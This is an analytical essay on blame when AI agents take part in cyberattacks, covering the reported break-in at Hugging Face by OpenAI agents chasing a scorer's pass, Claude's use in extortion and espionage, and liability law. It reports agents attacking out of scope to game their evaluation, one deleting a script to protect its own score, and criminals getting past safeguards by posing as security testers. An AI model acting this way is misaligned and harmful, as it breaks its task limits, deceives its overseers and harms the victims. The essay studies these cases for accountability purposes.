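The incident included something close to the test that Ward and colleagues propose. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. If they had wanted only the flag, they could have submitted it and stopped. They kept going because they thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI ran no such check, but their behaviour shows that they wanted a passing score. The attack was a means to that score, much as "monkey" was a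 means to "banana".

One of the main coordinating agents also hoped that the company's systems might be connected to the targets in the exercises. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. This would be expected if it had no interest in harming Hugging Face for its own sake. However, its record ends soon afterwards, and it may just have run out of budget.

It is less clear how stable the agents' aims were. One agent removed a script that would have told the others about the scorer, because the script might have spoiled that agent's own result. A second agent promised to take part in an experiment that would probably ruin its run, tried to put it off for two hours, and then seems to have agreed after another agent pressed it. The second agent had less to lose, because it thought the scorer would fail it anyway. The two may therefore have had the same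 priorities in different circumstances, or other agents may have talked the second one out of its aim.

METR's findings about motives are tentative. AI systems classified the agents' reasons, and the investigators didn't have time to check the results carefully. They used GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis. Instances of that model had taken part in the attack, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. The investigators couldn't question the main model in the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it.

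Even so, it is hard to attribute the attack to an aim that a person supplied. People gave the agents their exercises, and the instructions restricted them to the specified flaw. Many agents recognised that the attack was out of scope, and one reasoned that "The user only authorizes target server". About a quarter of the sampled agents were following assignments, but these came from other agents.

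The agents of 2026 came up with a plan to break into a company while pursuing a harmless goal. This weakens one argument for Claude's innocence, that a model can have a criminal aim only if a criminal gives it one. But the agents were newer models from a different developer, so their behavior doesn't show that Claude had aims of its own in 2025.

The comparison also shows why such an aim is hard to find when a person has given orders. We look for a personal motive when an employee searches a colleague's desk unprompted, but if his manager told him to, the order may be the whole explanation. Claude produced the extortion scheme because the criminal asked for one, so the scheme is weaker evidence about Claude's own aims than the attack on Hugging Face is about those of OpenAI's agents.

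The Hugging Face case suggests that if Claude had an aim of its own in 2025, that aim was more likely to be completing the task than making money. If so, the criminal didn't need Claude to care about ransoms, because he could make extortion the task and rely on Claude's drive to complete it.

Claude would then fail the ransom test, but it might still have intended the harm in another sense. Ward and colleagues' definition covers only *direct* intent, meaning the outcomes an agent is trying to bring about. They contrast this with *indirect* intent, which also includes the almost certain side effects of pursuing those outcomes. A man who blows up an aeroplane for the insurance money indirectly intends to kill the passengers, even if he would be happy for them to survive. If an instance of Claude knew that its ransom demand would almost certainly harm real people and wrote it only to complete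 the task, it would have indirectly intended that harm.

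## What the answer changes for operators, developers and models

The attackers in both campaigns are fully responsible whether Claude was a tool, a deceived agent or a co-principal. Even if an instance of Claude intended to harm the church, the criminal who asked it for an extortion scheme is no less guilty. The answer matters more for deciding what Anthropic should have done differently and how to change the model.

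### Why blame is not a fixed sum

If Claude deserves some of the blame, the people who used it are no less to blame. Suppose two sisters plan to poison their uncle for his money, and one buys the poison while the other stirs it into his soup. Each is wholly to blame for his death. If blame were a fixed sum, each would be only half as guilty as a lone poisoner, and they could cut their guilt to a third each by recruiting their brother. But recruiting him would not reduce either sister's blame, because it depends on what she knew, wanted and did.

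English criminal law doesn't divide guilt either. *Against Accomplice Liability* (Kaiserman, 2021) quotes the 1861 statute under which a helper can be "punished as a principal offender", and convicting the helper doesn't reduce the principal's guilt.

Compensation may explain why the idea is so tempting. If the uncle's widow loses £90,000, the sisters' payments to her should add up to that fixed loss, so whatever one sister pays, the other doesn't have to.

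A better argument for reducing the attackers' share of responsibility is that the extortionist, for example, may not have been able to attack 17 organisations without Claude. If it takes two people to push a boulder onto a car, perhaps each is a little less responsible than someone who could have done it alone. But any such reduction depends on how much the other cause contributed, and it would be the same if a gust of wind had supplied the second push. Claude did the same work whether it was a tool, a deceived agent or a co-principal, so the choice between those descriptions can't affect how responsible the attackers are. The reduction would also be small, because the attackers chose the crime and set Claude to work on it.

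### Matthias's responsibility gap

The opposite worry is that nobody is responsible. It got its name from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which argues roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives.
2. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through the manual, which says how the machine will behave. The operator then answers for normal use and the maker for defects.
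3. A learning machine can change its own rules while it is in use, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict what it will do.
4. Neither of them therefore has enough control for us to hold them responsible.

Matthias gives four examples of failures that no human wanted. A lift that learns from the traffic in an office building leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor, so he misses an important meeting. A robot pet learns to gallop because this saves its battery, and it runs into a child. A Mars vehicle drives into a hole, and a medical system wrongly diagnoses cancer.

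Claude only partly fits the third step. Its weights stay fixed while people use it, but its choices are still hard to predict. The argument fails for the attackers anyway, because they wanted the break-ins. Matthias mentions that a man who burns down his own house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, whereas the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. If the man instead held the candle to his neighbour's curtains, he would be responsible even though he couldn't predict which rooms would burn, because he wanted a fire and started one. Matthias needs prediction to connect people to harms they didn't want, but intention connects the arsonist and the attackers to the harm they caused.

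*The AI Criminal Mastermind* supports this conclusion, although Krook thinks the responsibility gap is a serious threat to criminal justice. He considers whether the user, the AI agent, the developer and any hired humans would be liable in each of five scenarios. He finds clear liability in only one of the 20 results, for a user who meant to commit a crime.

A different gap remains, because courts may be unable to find a guilty person. Krook discusses users who hide their identity, and Anthropic's reports describe the attackers of 2025 without naming them. The attackers are still to blame even if no court can find and punish them. Matthias's gap is a much bigger problem for the evaluation breaches of 2026, which nobody intended.

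### The developer's responsibility for misuse

Anthropic didn't want the attacks either, so its responsibility depends on whether it took enough care. The main argument against it is that the misuse was foreseeable. A company that sells a system capable of breaking into networks should expect some customers to use it for crime. Only weeks before it detected the espionage campaign, Anthropic had also published its report on the extortionist, who had used much the same cover story.

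Fairness is also at issue because the victims had not agreed to Anthropic's safeguards and, unlike Anthropic, had no way to improve them. If the attackers can't be found, the developer may be the only party a victim can sue.

A developer could argue, among other things, that the user's deliberate crime broke the chain of causation between the product and the harm. Krook would accept this only if the user got past the safeguards by sophisticated means, because otherwise a company could have weak safeguards and still escape liability. The 2025 campaigns are hard to judge by this test. Pretending to be a security tester is a very simple trick, but the espionage group also built a framework and disguised its tasks, which took skill.

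A second answer is that criminal law rarely punishes people for failing to act. Krook says the exceptions involve someone with the power to control the wrongdoer, such as a passenger who could prevent a crash, and he thinks a developer is not in that position. His argument is more convincing for a company that releases a model for anyone to download. Anthropic was monitoring its users and could ban them, so it was closer to that position than Krook suggests.

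A developer can also argue that it followed the accepted practice of its profession. In English law this is a defence to negligence only if the practice is logically defensible, so developers couldn't rely on this defence if the whole industry had poor safeguards.

Krook proposes several reforms:

- **An offence of bypassing guardrails.** It would apply to users who knowingly get a model past its safety measures.
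- **Strict liability for users.** They would answer for commonly known risks even without fault, much as the keeper of a dangerous animal does.
- **Company-level fault.** Australian law can infer a company's state of mind from its systems and policies. A developer that barely tested its product could therefore count as reckless even if no single employee was.
- **Strict liability for developers.** It would cover risks to whole societies, on the model of chemical manufacturers that pollute waterways.

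The guardrail offence would add little to the guilt of people who had already committed extortion or espionage. It could help prosecutors if an intrusion failed or was hard to prove, but Krook admits it might also cover researchers who bypass safeguards to study them.

Company-level fault is the most useful of these ideas for Anthropic's case, because it focuses on what the company did once it knew about the extortionist. Strict liability fits less well, because attacks on 17 or 30 organisations, though serious, probably aren't the society-wide harm Krook has in mind. He also points out that users can still get past safeguards after more than twenty years of research, so careful developers would be liable along with careless ones. Strict liability might be a fair way to pay for the damage, but it would not show that the developer had done anything wrong.

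### California's AB 316

California has already passed a narrower law, AB 316. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell wrote the bill in response to cases where AI had coaxed children into self-harm, according to her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

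Defendants keep their other defences and can still present evidence about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm and how far others were at fault. According to the California Legislature (2025), senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify its effect on such defences and evidence.

If one of the extortionist's victims sued Anthropic in California, AB 316 would bar the company from defending itself by saying that Claude had chosen the files and set the ransom on its own. Anthropic would have little reason to say so, because its natural defence is that a criminal did it, which the law still allows. The victim would also still have to show that Anthropic had been careless, because AB 316 creates no new duty.

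The law would matter more in the 2026 evaluation breaches, where the developer has no criminal to blame. It would also stop the extortionist from blaming Claude if a victim ever sued him.

AB 316 also makes it less important in a civil case whether Claude was a co-principal, since a developer couldn't escape liability by proving that it was. A lawyer might reply that the law allows evidence about the fault of any other "person or entity", and that Claude is an entity. A court would probably reject this argument because it would bring back the defence that the law was meant to remove.

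### What to change about the model

If Claude was a tool, the obvious remedy is better controls around it. Most of the measures Anthropic reports are of this kind, including the bans and screening tool that followed the extortion campaign and the extra monitoring and intelligence sharing in its September 2026 report.

Bans work poorly against people who can use somebody else's account. Many of the attackers in the 2026 report stole API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model at the customer's expense. One hacktivist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. Stolen keys also hide the attacker, because the activity appears to come from the customer.

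Controls on what a model will do avoid this problem because they work no matter who owns the account. Anthropic says two of its newer model families, Fable and Mythos, have safeguards that greatly reduce their ability to perform harmful hacking tasks. It found no malicious hacking with either family during the period the report covers. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the safeguards work, because attackers may have avoided those models for other reasons, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it finds.

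If Claude was a deceived agent, it needs better ways to check what people tell it. A developer could vet security professionals and give them wider access, but knowing who somebody is doesn't show that the target has agreed to a test. Two of the attackers might also have passed a check on their profession. One, in the September report, claimed to have collected payments of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to companies he had also broken into and extorted. The other was a student in another group who had interned at a security company and was applying for a hacking job at a second one.

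It would be safer to check each job, for example by asking the network's owner to confirm the test. Vetting schemes also attract criminals. Anthropic reports that some groups have tried to reach restricted models through "trusted access programs", AI vendors and evaluators.

If Claude was a co-principal, checking claims would not be enough, because the model would have been willing to help a criminal who told the truth. It would need its own reasons to refuse. A model that cared about what happened to the parishioners would refuse to threaten them, whoever asked and whatever documents they had. Anthropic's constitution for Claude is meant to instil reasons of this kind. Someone who thinks Claude is a tool can support the same training, but would regard the refusals as one more safeguard.

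To choose between these remedies, a developer could give the model the same requests without the lie. If the model refuses to break into a network when told that the owner hasn't agreed, the lie was the reason it complied before, and better checking should help. If it still complies, the problem is its willingness to break in without permission.

The published evidence suggests different remedies for the break-ins and the ransom work. The espionage operators "had to convince" Claude to start, which is a reason to check claims of permission before a break-in. The extortionist openly asked how to extort the church, so the remedy for the ransom work is a model that refuses. Training a model to raise the question of permission unprompted, which Opus 4.7 almost never did, would also help with the break-ins.

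### The cost to honest testers

All these measures will sometimes block legitimate work, because an authorised break-in involves many of the same steps as a criminal one. Even an accurate filter can refuse more honest people than criminals.

Suppose 10,000 people ask a model to help them break into a network, and 100 of them are criminals while the rest are honest testers. A filter that stops 90 per cent of the criminals and wrongly refuses 5 per cent of the testers would turn away 90 criminals and 495 testers. If the developer vetted four-fifths of the testers and exempted them from the filter, the filter would wrongly refuse only 99. But if ten criminals also got through the vetting, it would stop only 81 criminals. These figures are made up, but any filter involves a similar trade-off.

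A refusal also harms the tester's client, whose network may keep a flaw that a criminal later finds. Freelancers and small firms would probably suffer most, since they are less likely to have the paperwork a vetting scheme requires. Some criminals will also just use other tools. Anthropic mentions PentAGI, a publicly available framework that reproduces much of the software the espionage group had to build.

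The inconvenience that refusals cause honest testers is a reason to be strictest about requests that none of them needs to make, such as planning the sale of a client's data to criminals. Refusing to scan a network would inconvenience nearly every tester.

### Whether punishing an AI would achieve anything

If Claude was a co-principal, that raises the question of whether to punish it as well as retrain it. In a 2019 article, the legal scholars Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch considered punishing AI, mainly for harms for which no human can be held criminally responsible. They reject the idea because of its drawbacks and the radical legal changes it would require. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law on people, perhaps with wider civil liability. They still think a coherent case for punishing AI could be built. Courts already punish companies, which have no minds of their own, and punishing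 AI could be justified in a similar way. It might deter future harms and show victims that society condemns what happened to them.

Both 2025 campaigns had guilty humans behind them, so even the arguments for punishing AI apply poorly here. Condemning Claude might please the attackers if it distracted people from the attackers' own actions.

Krook mainly objects that there is nothing suitable to punish. If a court punished one instance, the user could open a new chat and commit the same crime again. If it punished the whole model, it would also punish instances that had done nothing wrong, and the honest customers who relied on them would lose out.

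Krook also compares AI agents to psychopaths, who promise to learn their lesson and then do the same thing again. He assumes more than anyone knows about what models feel, but his practical point doesn't depend on that. An instance can apologise without affecting the next one, which starts with no memory of the apology.

He considers some ways around this. Before admitting agents, a platform could require them to read about the punishments earlier agents received. Or a user's agents could be grouped into an "algorithmic corporation" with its own money, which a court could fine or bankrupt. The first would be a kind of instruction, and might work as one. The second gives the owner a reason to be careful, but if a criminal used stolen keys, the penalty would fall on somebody else.

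Blame may still be useful if it helps people find the right fault. If a developer decides that Claude was too trusting, or too willing, the developer knows what to correct, and retraining can then change every future instance of the model. But retraining doesn't require believing that the model deserves to suffer. Shutting a model down in response to a wrong can also make the fault harder to find, as METR's investigators found after the attack on Hugging Face.
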